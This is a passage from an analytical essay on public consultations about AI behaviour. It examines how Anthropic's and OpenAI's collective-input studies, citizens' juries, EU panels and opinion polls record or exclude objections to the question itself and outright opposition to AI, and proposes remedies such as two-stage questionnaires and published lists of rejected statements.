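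The researchers tested the full and core sets on new replies to 140 of the requests. The 982 participants, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries, ranked three replies to each request. The scores matched only a little over 60% of individual choices, but they ordered pairs of replies the same way as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time for the full set and 76% for the core set. The two sets gave the same order for about 90% of pairs.

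The core set may still lose something important. The combined ranking averages everyone's positions, so a small group of dissenters barely affects it, and a list without their criteria can predict it just as well. A better test would measure how well each set predicts the rankings of people whose criteria didn't make the core. Hitzig and colleagues make a similar recommendation for contested requests, which is to report results for subgroups or under different weightings.

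### Several defaults instead of one

If a short list can't represent everyone, a developer might offer more than one list. The company in the example could build a comforting chatbot and a blunt one and let each user choose. Agnes would get the candour she wants, and the seventy would keep rule a.

A slate of statements is a natural starting point for such a menu. Fish and colleagues tested theirs on abortion policy, where one compromise statement would probably satisfy few people. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and matched each statement to an equal share of a new sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. An earlier version of the study applied the same approach to opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. These are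 good results for describing opinion, but the participants were judging a text and didn't have to live with a policy based on it.

A menu still needs a default for people who never open it. If the default is a, the thirty have to find and change it, and those who don't will get their last choice. Assigning defaults by lottery, with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of d, would treat the two camps in proportion to their size. But if nobody changed their default, 42% of users on average would have the rule they like least, compared with 30% if everyone started with a. Starting everyone on b would give nobody their last choice, and both camps could still switch. In that design, the proportional veto determines the default and the slate supplies the alternatives.

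Separate settings work best when the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses. If Agnes thinks constant comfort harms lonely people, choosing a blunt setting for herself won't resolve her objection, because her neighbours will still be using the comforting one. "Deploy none of these" also can't be one of the settings. Emil can decline to use the chatbot, but he wanted the company not to sell it to anyone.

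## Rejecting the question itself

Dora does not want to choose between warmth and candour in a chatbot for lonely people, because she thinks candour from a friend is a form of warmth. Votes, averages and vetoes compare the options on a list, so they cannot record her view that the list is wrong.

The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel wrote in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976) that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "When did the chatbot last lie to you?" presupposes that it has lied. If it never has, every date is wrong, and an honest person has to correct the question instead of answering it.

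Some people reject a question for other reasons. Asked whether the chatbot should be warm or candid, they might object in any of these ways:

| Form of objection | Example | What the organiser could do |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | "The two don't conflict." | Look for cases where they do, and rewrite the question if there are none |
| Missing option | "It should ask each user which they want." | Add the option |
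| Wrong topic | "What matters is whether people stop seeing their friends." | Ask about that instead, or as well |
| Wrong people | "Ask people who are lonely, not me." | Recruit them |

A missing option is technically a false assumption too, since a closed question presupposes that one of the listed answers is right. It belongs in a separate category because an organiser can quickly fix it by adding the option. Someone who objects to the topic or to the choice of participants may accept that the question has a good answer and still think the exercise is a waste of time.

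Objectors can also be mistaken. If a user asks why his sister has stopped calling, and the likely reason is that she has had enough of him, a candid reply will not feel very warm. An organiser who knows that Dora objected could put this case to her and see whether she changes her mind.

### What participants read before they could object

Anthropic's study admitted only people who picked generative AI in two screening questions, one about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and the other about news articles they had read in the last four months. Huang and colleagues added the filter because pilots without it had produced more spam, and attempts to teach people about the topic had not solved the problem. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

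That figure is not very reassuring, because having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about generative AI and discussed it within the past month. A woman who had heard of ChatGPT and decided it had nothing to do with her would have failed both questions, and she might also have said that the researchers were asking about the wrong thing. The paper doesn't report how many people the filter excluded.

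Those who got in saw instructions asking for principles for the AI's behaviour. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements. The researchers tried to include a range of opinion and labelled eight of the statements as potentially controversial. One is that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and another is roughly the reverse. But all 21 are about what "the AI" should or shouldn't do, and none is about who should own it, who should profit from it or where people would be better off without it.

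Huang and colleagues thought the seed statements were unlikely to have made a material difference, since 275 statements were in circulation by the end and mainly the first few voters would have seen the seeds. This is a fair point about the seeds' content, but their form could have had a longer effect. The first contributors could model their statements on the seeds, and later contributors could model theirs on those. Participants also had to vote on existing statements before writing their own, so they had already read many rules for an AI's conduct and perhaps no objections to the exercise.

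Organisers could measure this by giving a random half of participants a few seed statements that question the exercise, such as "Users should write these rules, not the general public", and then counting how many objections each half writes.

Polis also makes it difficult to object that a statement rests on a mistake, because participants can't reply to one another. Dora would have to submit "Warmth and candour don't conflict" as a separate statement, and the people voting on it might never have seen the one she was answering. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) criticises the platform for treating agreement as a pattern in votes on statements without their context. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. He could find no substantive connection between the statements that the software had identified as the group's consensus. This is only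 one person's experience, but a list of popular statements does seem a poor place to look for an argument about the question.

OpenAI's participants had less room to change the subject, because the company selected every request in advance. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the requests came from scenarios covering twelve principles in the February 2025 Model Spec, including "Be empathetic" and "Assume an objective point of view". The researchers picked principles that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion, which avoided wasting participants' time on questions with a clear answer. It also meant that the company decided which of its rules were open to dispute. If a participant's main worry was about another principle, or about something the Model Spec doesn't mention, the requests didn't prompt them to raise it.

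Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the six ready-made criteria shown with each request may have anchored people's answers or missed concerns that mattered to them. They also acknowledge that the choice of requests determined which trade-offs the study could reveal.

### What moderators and classifiers removed

Only about a quarter of the statements in Anthropic's study remained after moderation. The researchers set their criteria beforehand, using existing guidelines for Polis. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

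Huang and colleagues counted a statement as relevant if it could become a training principle. Their two examples of irrelevant statements are "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Both are on topic in the ordinary sense, but they removed the first because the model had no means of reporting anything, and the second because keeping the model up to date would take more than a change to its constitution.

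Training principles usually begin "Choose the response that", and an instruction to prefer the reply that reports a crime is useless if neither of the two replies can report one. This is a sound reason to leave the statement out of the constitution, but it depended on what chatbots could do in 2023. Many AI agents can now send email and search the web, so both statements would raise practical questions about how agents behave.

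Most objections to the question would fail the same test, whatever the technology. No reply from a chatbot can satisfy "Ask lonely people first" or "One company shouldn't be deciding this", and a moderator can't rewrite such a statement as a rule for the AI without changing its meaning. One statement that was accepted changed in a similar way, from a demand on users to a requirement on the model. A participant wrote "AI should only be used as a tool for good", which most naturally refers to how people use AI. The researchers merged it with two others into a statement that the AI should be oriented towards the good, and the final principle requires the model to choose the response "most oriented towards the good".

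Phrasing could therefore decide whether an objection was put to a vote. "AI should not give advice" challenges one of the main uses of a chatbot, but it is phrased as a rule, so it went to a vote and lost. If the same participant had written "People should get advice from other people", a moderator could reasonably have removed it as irrelevant.

The paper doesn't show how often this happened, because it doesn't break down the roughly 850 missing statements by reason for removal. Most of them could be duplicates, and the number that objected to the question could be zero or a hundred.

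The language models that OpenAI's researchers used as classifiers also removed entries that didn't follow instructions, such as "Yes" and "+1". Losing these did no harm, but a participant who writes "You are asking about the wrong thing" hasn't followed instructions either, and there is no obvious reason a classifier would treat that entry differently.

Hitzig and colleagues give no example of such an entry, and there may not have been any. Readers can't tell from either version of the dataset, because the researchers made both after the cleaning. The researchers admit that the classifiers' decisions may reflect the quirks of the models, and say that human review and the release of the fuller version reduce the problem. Readers can use the fuller version to check how the researchers produced the short lists, but not to check what the classifiers had already removed.

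Some objections are kept because they can also be written as rules for a chatbot. In one request, a user wanted help adopting a child from Guatemala with forged papers and bribes. The short list of criteria for the response includes advising the user to consult experts in Guatemalan adoption law, which amounts to saying that a chatbot is the wrong adviser. A participant who thinks OpenAI is the wrong body to set the rules can't write that objection as a rule for the chatbot.

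An organiser can also report an answer that doesn't fit the question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise about which AI risks deserve priority. One of its four main findings is that people were more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. This is close to a "wrong topic" answer, and it is in the summary because the organisers chose to treat it as a finding.

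### Juries and panels that could not change the question

Organisers of a citizens' jury can keep an objection out of the discussion, even though participants have no 140-character limit and no moderator can delete what they say before others hear it. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe how they did this in a jury they helped to run in Brussels.

The jury considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households get electricity when there isn't enough for everyone. A lottery picked 20 residents from 100 volunteers, and nine were left by the end of the third eight-hour session. Early in the planning, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this. They thought the question was legitimate, but the larger AI research project they belonged to required a narrower focus. They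 had also adopted guidance ethics, a method that covers how to guide a technology into society but excludes the question of whether it belongs there.

One juror complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased in several ways, mainly because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The doubt also came up indirectly in an exercise where jurors had to decide which of two fictional households should get power, using only brief descriptions. They talked about solidarity and vulnerability, and the researchers concluded that the discussion implied some dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

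None of this appears in the jury's main output, a list of seven principles that each state what "the AI system must" do. One requires the system to take users' objections into account, but that would help only once the system was running. The juror's complaint is on record because the questionnaire had space for it and the researchers chose to publish it.

The choice of experts narrowed the question too. The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing groups could have spoken in principle, but the organisers left them out for practical reasons and because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. These members might have described ways of coping with a shortage without AI, such as neighbours sharing the energy they generate. The jurors were unlikely to consider such options if nobody in the room knew about them.

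There is little reason to doubt the researchers' account of the instruction, since it reflects badly on them. The study is weaker evidence of what jurors wanted, because it covers a single small jury and quotes one complaint. Pop Stefanija and Heyman argue, following the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, that the people affected should pose the problem. They admit that this was difficult in their own case, because no public was already worried about AI and power shortages and the researchers had to create one.

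Governments have run larger panels with similar limits. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two of them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds. It asked which principles and actions should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". In Belnap and Steel's terms, the question presupposes that someone will develop virtual worlds. A participant who thought the money would be better spent on something else had no direct way to say so.

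The panel's sessions made it hard to challenge the presupposition. On the second day, participants made collages of good and bad virtual worlds in 2050, which became the basis for later work. They submitted questions to a committee of experts but got answers only at the end of the first weekend, interspersed with jokes from an improvised theatre group. In a later session, the organisers showed a promotional video about Renault's industrial metaverse without presenting a critical view. People can hardly judge whether a question about a technology is the right one if they don't know what the technology is, and one participant was still asking what the metaverse was during the final weekend.

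The second panel, in 2024, asked 60 Belgians about AI. After a talk on AI in defence, a participant pointed out that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, though the speaker later briefly mentioned the point. For the last session, the organisers changed the speaker line-up to "re-balance" what they considered a high level of criticism of AI among participants.

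The organisers could defend the change as an attempt to balance the information, which is a normal aim in deliberation. But according to Petit and Oleart, most speakers had been positive about AI from the start, and none had criticised it directly. If people become critical after hearing mostly favourable speakers, bringing in different speakers to correct their mood is a way of steering the result.

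Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels lent public support to policies the EU had already adopted under the influence of large technology companies. They attended every session, although in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. Their account of the wording and moderation is specific and fairly convincing. Their claim that the framing produced the results is harder to support. More than a quarter of the first panel's 23 recommendations dealt with research, innovation, development and the labour market, in line with EU policy, but some participants may simply have liked the policy. A panel given a more open question would have been a useful comparison.

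They also judge the Belgian question a little too harshly. It asked for the panel's view of the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, and "there should be less of it" is a valid answer.

### Participants who widened the question

The UK's People's Panel on AI had a different task. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, other organisations ran a series of public events alongside it called the AI Fringe. The summit focused on the most advanced AI systems, while the Fringe aimed to include a wider range of subjects and speakers. The campaign group Connected by Data arranged for 11 members of the public, chosen by lottery, to spend four days attending Fringe events, questioning experts and deliberating before giving their verdict.

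*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that, among other things, the panel was glad to hear that week that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. The panel wanted to hear more about topics including AI and the climate, the power that technologists hold, the harms AI already causes through social media, and how citizens should be involved. It also wanted to hear more about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, so its interests covered future risks as well as present problems.

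These are mostly "wrong topic" objections, and they became part of the panel's published findings because its job was to review the events. The London organisers wanted panel members to ask why nobody was discussing an issue, whereas a Brussels juror who asked that was departing from the plan. Janet, a panel member, thought the panel would keep meeting people who said that ordinary citizens can't understand AI. She responded that the panel could ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?"

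The panel's seven recommendations also went well beyond how AI systems should behave. They included a global governing body, a tax fund for retraining, and a continuing national conversation, with the panel continuing as part of it. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) introduces a later summary that adds red lines, such as no replacement of human judges and jurors.

This account comes from the people who ran the panel, and asking people what is missing will produce a list of omissions. The account still shows that a small group can criticise an agenda after a few days. Representatives of Google, Mozilla and others responded to the recommendations on the day, but nobody was obliged to act on them.

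An earlier British debate gave people a say in the question from the start. In 2003 the government had to decide whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Its biotechnology advisers recommended a national debate in which the public would frame the issues. The organisers of the debate, called *GM Nation?*, began in November 2002 with nine workshops. Eight were for people with no particular involvement in the subject, who talked about what mattered to them before the organisers wrote any questions. They then used the workshop results to prepare the debate's materials and questionnaire.

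The debate took place in June and July 2003, with more than 600 meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. The official report found that people's concerns went far beyond whether GM food was safe to eat. They asked who would profit, whether the country needed the crops, and why they should trust the government or large companies to tell them the truth.

Most people at the meetings had chosen to attend, and many already opposed GM crops. *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), an independent evaluation by Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, found much less outright opposition in a survey of the general public. The organisers had anticipated this self-selection and also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement to meet twice in small groups. They were more open to possible benefits but shared many of the wider worries, so the new questions did not come only from campaigners.

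The government replied in March 2004. It ruled out a blanket ban, said it would judge each crop on the scientific evidence, and conditionally approved one variety of maize. The company behind the maize withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions. Participants had widened the debate to include who would profit, but under EU law the decision on each crop depended on risks to health and the environment, so that question had no place in it.

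### Is it neutral to enforce a scope?

Organisers can defend removing objections to the question by arguing that every process needs a scope. Without one, a discussion of chatbots would turn into one about house prices. On this view, removing answers outside the scope only enforces it, and the removal is neutral because the rule applies to everyone.

Much of this is right. A study that can change only a model's constitution would mislead people if it asked them to vote on matters the constitution can't affect. The rule also applies to all sides: it would remove both "AI will make us all rich" and "AI will make us all poor". Removing them favours neither warmth nor candour, so the result is neutral between answers to the organiser's question.

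Enforcing a consultation's scope favours the question the organiser chose over other questions. Suppose 100 people are asked how a chatbot should respond to a lonely person, and 48 want warmth, 32 want candour and 20 reject the question. If the organiser correctly applies the scope and removes the 20, warmth has the support of 60% of the rest, and the company can announce that most people want a warm chatbot. If the 20 are included, warmth has 48% and no position has a majority.

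Even-handed moderation can't correct another imbalance. In the Brussels jury, the claim that "the city needs no AI to share out electricity" was outside the scope, and so was the opposite claim. But nobody had to argue that the city needs AI for this, because the whole exercise assumed it. Removing both claims therefore silences only the people who reject that assumption.

A rough test for any removal is whether the question would still make sense if the removed statement were true. If people are asked how polite an AI should be and someone says it should keep up with current events, the question still makes sense, so removing the statement only keeps the discussion on topic. But if people are asked whether warmth or candour should take priority and someone says the two never conflict, the question makes no sense if that person is right, so removing the statement protects the question from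 criticism.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that some issues are "organized into politics while others are organized out". Two others, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda as well as by winning a vote on it.

It therefore matters who sets the scope, and in these cases it was usually someone who had a use for the result. Anthropic's researchers needed principles that would work in training, and OpenAI's wanted to compare opinion with the company's own rules. The Brussels researchers belonged to a project on AI. The Commission chose topics that matched its current policy work and that its departments were willing to take on. According to Petit and Oleart, the consultancy that helped run the virtual worlds panel had lobbied for a panel on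 technology.

None of this is necessarily sinister, because a sponsor can act only on what it controls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process leaves out organisational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from work on them. But a sponsor's limits are a reason to leave a statement out of the constitution, not out of the record, a distinction the neutrality argument misses. A company can decline to train on "One company shouldn't be deciding this" and still report that 40 people wrote it.

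### Four remedies

Letting participants set the agenda deals with a bad question before anyone has to answer it. The German-speaking community of Belgium has done this permanently since 2019. A council of 24 citizens chooses the topics, and separate citizens' assemblies then deliberate on them. For a single project, a few open workshops like those before *GM Nation?* would be enough to find missing options and false assumptions.

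The approach takes time, and Anthropic's pilots suggest that people given no starting point can be confused about what they are being asked to do. It also does little for those who say the organiser is asking the wrong people, because those same people would set the agenda. Workshops on the lonely person's chatbot, for example, would need to include lonely people.

*A vote on the question* takes fewer resources. All participants could answer "Is this the right question to ask?" at the beginning and end, with space to explain. Asking twice would capture objections from people who later drop out and from those who form an objection along the way. Organisers should say beforehand what will happen if many people answer no.

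A simple majority would be a poor threshold for acting on objections to the question, because 20 objectors out of 100 would lose and the organiser could then claim that the public had endorsed it. A lower threshold would work better if the response were modest. For example, if a tenth of participants object for similar reasons, the organiser could put an alternative question to everyone. This would let ten people out of 100 get another question asked without stopping the other 90 from answering the first.

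A published list of excluded submissions would let outsiders check the moderators' work. Polis keeps rejected statements and the votes on them, which allowed Gelauff to study more than a thousand of these statements, so the list would take almost no work to produce. Each entry needs to include the reason for removal. Organisers would have to withhold personal information and the worst abuse, but they could still publish how many entries this affected.

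Few people will read 850 rejected statements, but an independent reader could check a random 100. If five were objections to the question, there would be roughly 40 in all. The same check would work for criteria that a language model removed, and would also show whether the model tends to mistake objections for spam. But publishing the rejected statements comes too late for participants to vote on them.

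*Requiring the sponsor to answer* would give objectors a reply. In the Belgian system, the parliament has to discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. A company could do the same for objections by grouping them and publishing a response to each group within, say, three months. An acceptable answer to the complaint about the wrong people would be "We asked the general public because anyone may become lonely," and those who complained could then respond to that reason.

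Sponsors can meet such a duty with empty phrases, and some objections are addressed to someone else. OpenAI can explain why it chose twelve principles, but it can't say whether a government should be choosing them instead. The British government answered the GM debate in writing and at length, but many participants were still dissatisfied. They at least learned which of their questions the government was willing to consider.

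The last two remedies work best together. A list of objections makes it harder for the sponsor to answer only the easy ones, but the sponsor can ignore the list unless it also has a duty to answer. For a company with a fixed budget and a training deadline, these remedies are also the easiest to adopt, because neither requires it to change the question. An organiser who has not yet written the question should start with the workshops, because adding Dora's objection to a draft is much easier than explaining later why 1,000 people never saw it.

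## Opposing the technology in a process about how it should behave

Emil thinks no company should sell companion machines to lonely people. When a company asks whether the machine should be warm or candid, neither answer expresses his view. General questions about AI don't help him much either, because they tend to group his view with milder ones. "AI is moving too fast" and "nobody should build this" are both criticisms, but a company would have to do very different things to address them.

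### Too fast, too risky, not for this use, not at all

An organiser can separate these objections by asking what would satisfy the person who raises them.

| Objection | Applied to the chatbot for lonely people | What would satisfy the objector |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | "Give people a few years to get used to this." | A delay |
| Too risky | "It might encourage someone to hurt himself." | Good evidence that it won't |
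| Not for this use | "Let it look up bus times, not keep people company." | A ban on that use |
| Not at all | "Nobody should build machines that talk like people." | Not building them, or withdrawing them |

People move between these positions. Someone who calls the chatbot too risky but rejects every kind of evidence the company offers probably objects to it for another reason.

The label also depends on which technology the question covers. If Emil is happy for hospitals to use AI to read scans but opposes this chatbot outright, his view is "not for this use" when the question is about AI in general and outright opposition when it is about the chatbot. An organiser who wants to count opponents has to specify the technology first.

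### What US polls in late 2026 measured

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly.

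Someone who wants AI abolished would presumably choose "too fast", the closest option, and so would someone who wants a six-month delay. The 64% therefore probably includes nearly everyone who wants a ban, but it doesn't show how many there are. Other answers in the poll suggest that many of the 64% want something milder. About half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Since 64% said "too fast", at least one adult in seven gave both answers.

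An earlier poll included a "not sure" answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The "too quickly" share is almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, while the other two shares are a combined 14 points lower. When a poll reports no "not sure" answer, the unsure seem to end up mostly in "about right" or "too slow", though these two polls were seven months apart and differed somewhat in method.

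Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to asking about a halt. It gave people four options for what US companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down. Another 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". That stop would be temporary, so the answer is a version of "too risky". Some of the 30% would accept the result of an evaluation, but others may have picked the answer because it was the closest to "never". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

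The highest figure for opposition comes from a question about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outdoes people at almost any task. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about it, and 58% opposed companies building it. A survey by such a firm deserves less weight than the university polls, but the result does not contradict theirs, because a person can oppose superintelligence and still want companies to keep improving translation software.

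Questions about general feelings toward AI measure support for a ban even less directly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey he cites, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. Because the surveys used different wordings, the negative result is unlikely to come from any one survey's phrasing. But someone who is concerned about AI could hold any of the four objections, or none. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues more generally that polls give only a broad indication of how the public would judge particular proposals.

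These results don't show whether most Americans want a ban on AI or only a few do. To find out, a pollster would have to offer "nobody should build it" as an answer alongside "only for some uses" and "only more slowly".

### "It should not exist, but if it does"

People who oppose a technology often have views on how it should behave. Emil, an opponent, might say, "No company should sell this chatbot. If one does, the chatbot should keep sending people back to other human beings." An organiser with a form about behaviour can record the second sentence much more easily than the first, and may think that Emil has dropped his objection.

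Philosophers call the duty in his second sentence a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies when someone has broken, or is going to break, another duty. Roderick Chisholm drew attention to such duties in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). They are common in daily life. For example, people should keep their promises and apologise if they break one, but the duty to apologise doesn't permit them to break promises.

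The standard logic of obligation had trouble with duties that apply when someone violates another duty. In James Forrester's example from *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan* (1984), Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, and in the standard system a person who ought to do one thing ought also to do whatever it entails. So if Smith does murder Jones, the system implies that he ought to murder him.

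An organiser makes the same mistake by reasoning from "the chatbot should send people back to human beings" to "there should be a chatbot".

One solution, which Bengt Hansson set out in *An Analysis of Some Deontic Logics* (1969), is to attach a condition to each duty and to rank the possible situations from best to worst. The formula

O(A | B)

means that A ought to be the case given B. It is true if A holds in the best of the situations where B holds. Compare Emil's ranking with that of Greta, who would like the chatbot on sale:

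| Rank | Emil | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No chatbot | A chatbot that sends people back to others |
| Middle | A chatbot that sends people back to others | No chatbot |
| Worst | A chatbot that keeps them talking | A chatbot that keeps them talking |

Emil ranks having no chatbot above having any chatbot, so he thinks there ought not to be one. Among chatbots, he ranks highest the one that sends people back to other people, so he thinks a chatbot ought to do that if one exists. Both views follow from the same ranking, and the second does not weaken the first.

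Greta's ranking gives the same conditional duty. If the form covers only how the chatbot should behave, she and Emil tick the same box even though they disagree about whether it should exist.

Once the company has launched the chatbot, Emil's first sentence becomes a demand to withdraw the chatbot, which the company can still do. Smith, by contrast, can't bring Jones back to life, and philosophers disagree about what becomes of a duty that someone has broken for good.

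### Asking in two stages

A questionnaire can record both parts of Emil's view by asking two questions:

1. Should any company sell this chatbot? (Yes / No / No opinion)
2. Whatever you answered, suppose a company does sell it. Should it keep sending people back to other human beings?

Suppose 100 people answer, and everyone has an opinion:

| | It should | It need not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
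| Sell it | 47 | 18 | 65 |
| Do not sell it | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, 47 want a companion chatbot that sends users back to other people. Another 33 would rather have no chatbot and want this rule as a second best. If the company asked only the second question, it could report that 80% of the public supports the product. It can properly count all 80 people when it writes the rule, but not when it estimates demand for the chatbot.

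An opponent could use the second question to sabotage the product by supporting a rule that would make it useless. Another might vote against a sensible rule because it would make the product more respectable. Organisers can check whether such votes change the result by reporting the two groups separately. Among the 65 who would allow the sale, 72% want the rule, so it has a majority with or without the opponents. If excluding the opponents reversed the result, readers would need to know.

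It is better to ask "should anyone sell this?" first, because it may sound like a formality after twenty questions about tone and privacy. The form should also let people skip the questions about how the product should behave, and say that answering them does not count as agreeing to the product.

Existing polls contain parts of this design. Besides its question about pace, Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes. Since 30% had chosen to stop development, at least 16% of the sample, or more than half of those who would stop it, also supported rules for companies that continue. The exact overlap is unknown because Quinnipiac University Poll reports the two results separately.

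### Canadian calls for a ban, filed as improvements

Real participants give conditional answers without prompting. Between November 2025 and April 2026, a Canadian project called Gen(Z)AI held four youth forums on AI, in Toronto, Montréal, Vancouver and Halifax. It posted the forums' recommendations on a public consultation website run by Make.org, where anyone in Canada could vote and comment. The *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* records 4,364 participants, 15,974 votes and 5,931 comments.

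One recommendation was to make chatbots less flattering to their users. A participant commented that AI should be "banned completely but I do think reducing its agreeability will definitely help". Another, commenting on a plan to fund public education on AI, wrote that "AI literacy programming is vital, if things continue in the way they've been going", and added that they would rather see society move away from using AI. Both are nearly explicit contrary-to-duty answers, since each supports a measure for managing a technology that the participant would rather society did not use.

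For each recommendation, the site asked how far people agreed with it and, usually, whether they had ideas for improving it. It did not ask whether they opposed the technology. Opponents said so in the comment box, and the analysts listed calls for a ban among the ideas for improvement.

| Recommendation to the federal government | Agree | Comments that called for a ban or tight restriction |
|---|---|---|
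| Label AI-generated content and let users hide it | 96% | 17% of 277 |
| Reduce harmful design, including flattery by chatbots | 90% | 20% of 121 |
| Check ages before giving access to generative AI | 73% | 17% of 101 |
| Build safety into platforms that children can use | 74% | 34% of 94, for minors |

Calls for a ban didn't directly address how to improve a label, but the analysts gave these comments their own category, reported its size and quoted from it. Their summary also mentions that some people wanted limits or bans. Readers learn more about opponents here than from most such exercises.

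Readers of the summary don't learn how the opponents voted. Someone who would ban generative AI could easily "completely agree" that platforms should label its output, but the summary treats the high levels of agreement as validating the recommendations. The site collected votes and comments from the same people, so the analysts could publish the votes of those who called for a ban. That would come close to having asked a two-stage question.

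The percentages are shares of comments, not of young Canadians. Anyone could join, the organisers advertised on social media, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write something. The 17% on labelling is about 47 comments, and 575 people voted on that question.

Opposition may also have lowered support for a recommendation that took AI use for granted. Only 62% agreed with funding AI literacy programmes, and 15% disagreed. The most common suggestion, in 20% of 112 comments, was to discourage people from using AI rather than teach them how to use it. After each forum, the site also asked what other topics deserved attention. Of the 720 replies, 28% concerned the environment, 16% jobs and 10% art and copyright. These are among the reasons people give for opposing AI, but because the question asked about topics, the replies count as suggestions for a future agenda rather than as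 opposition.

### Irish juries with a collective verdict

The National Youth Council of Ireland ran six citizens' juries on AI, each with eight members aged roughly 12 to 22. *Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026) reports their verdicts, which distinguish between different kinds of objection.

The jury on the environment wanted Ireland to keep its moratorium on new data centres until it had systems to keep them within its emissions targets, but did not oppose the centres themselves. The jury on chatbots said that Ireland should not use chatbots in its youth mental health system, and set no condition under which it could. It nonetheless opposed a ban on AI applications for young people and asked for stronger regulation instead. The jury on laws opposed a ban for under-16s. Within a day, a group of teenagers could evidently distinguish between delaying a technology, rejecting a particular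 use of it and rejecting it entirely.

The verdicts on the environment, chatbots, misinformation and education include no vote shares or dissenting statements, because the method "does not aim to record or analyse each participant's individual views" and encourages jurors to reach a collective position. When a jury of eight opposes a ban, all eight may have opposed it, or three may have wanted one and given way to the others. Two members of each jury checked the draft report against the original notes. This helps prevent staff from misreporting the jury's verdict, but it does less to ensure that a dissenting juror's view is represented.

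Microsoft Ireland's national technology officer wrote the briefing papers because the organisers wanted to include the industry's perspective. Most of the juries also heard from an outside expert, such as an online safety coordinator from a children's rights group. There is nothing wrong with hearing from industry, but a record of jurors' views in the morning and afternoon would have helped readers judge the industry's influence.

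### Forty people in Lausanne and forty in Snohomish County

EPFL, a Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and produced 20 proposals. Beforehand, the organisers surveyed 734 people. Of these, 37% felt positive about AI and its impact on society, 30% felt neutral and 31% felt negative. If the 40 participants resembled that group, about a dozen arrived with a negative view.

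According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the participants narrowed their concerns step by step:

1. By the end of the first weekend they had grouped them into eight sets of issues.
2. They merged some of these and set one aside as a separate theme, which left five.
3. Working groups wrote objectives and proposals for each issue.
4. The whole assembly debated the proposals and, where necessary, voted on which to keep.

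The assembly chose its own issues, so a participant could have proposed stopping or restricting AI. The final report does not show whether anyone did. It gives no vote counts, does not list the proposals that lost or name the issue the assembly set aside, and contains no minority statement.

The preamble, which draws on remarks that participants made at the end, still contains some resistance. Participants found an "all-AI" world neither desirable nor appealing, asked that people not use AI systematically in every area of life, and wanted everyone to stay free not to use it. The preamble also says that all participants recognised AI's immense potential to improve society, which would misrepresent any of the 40 who disagreed.

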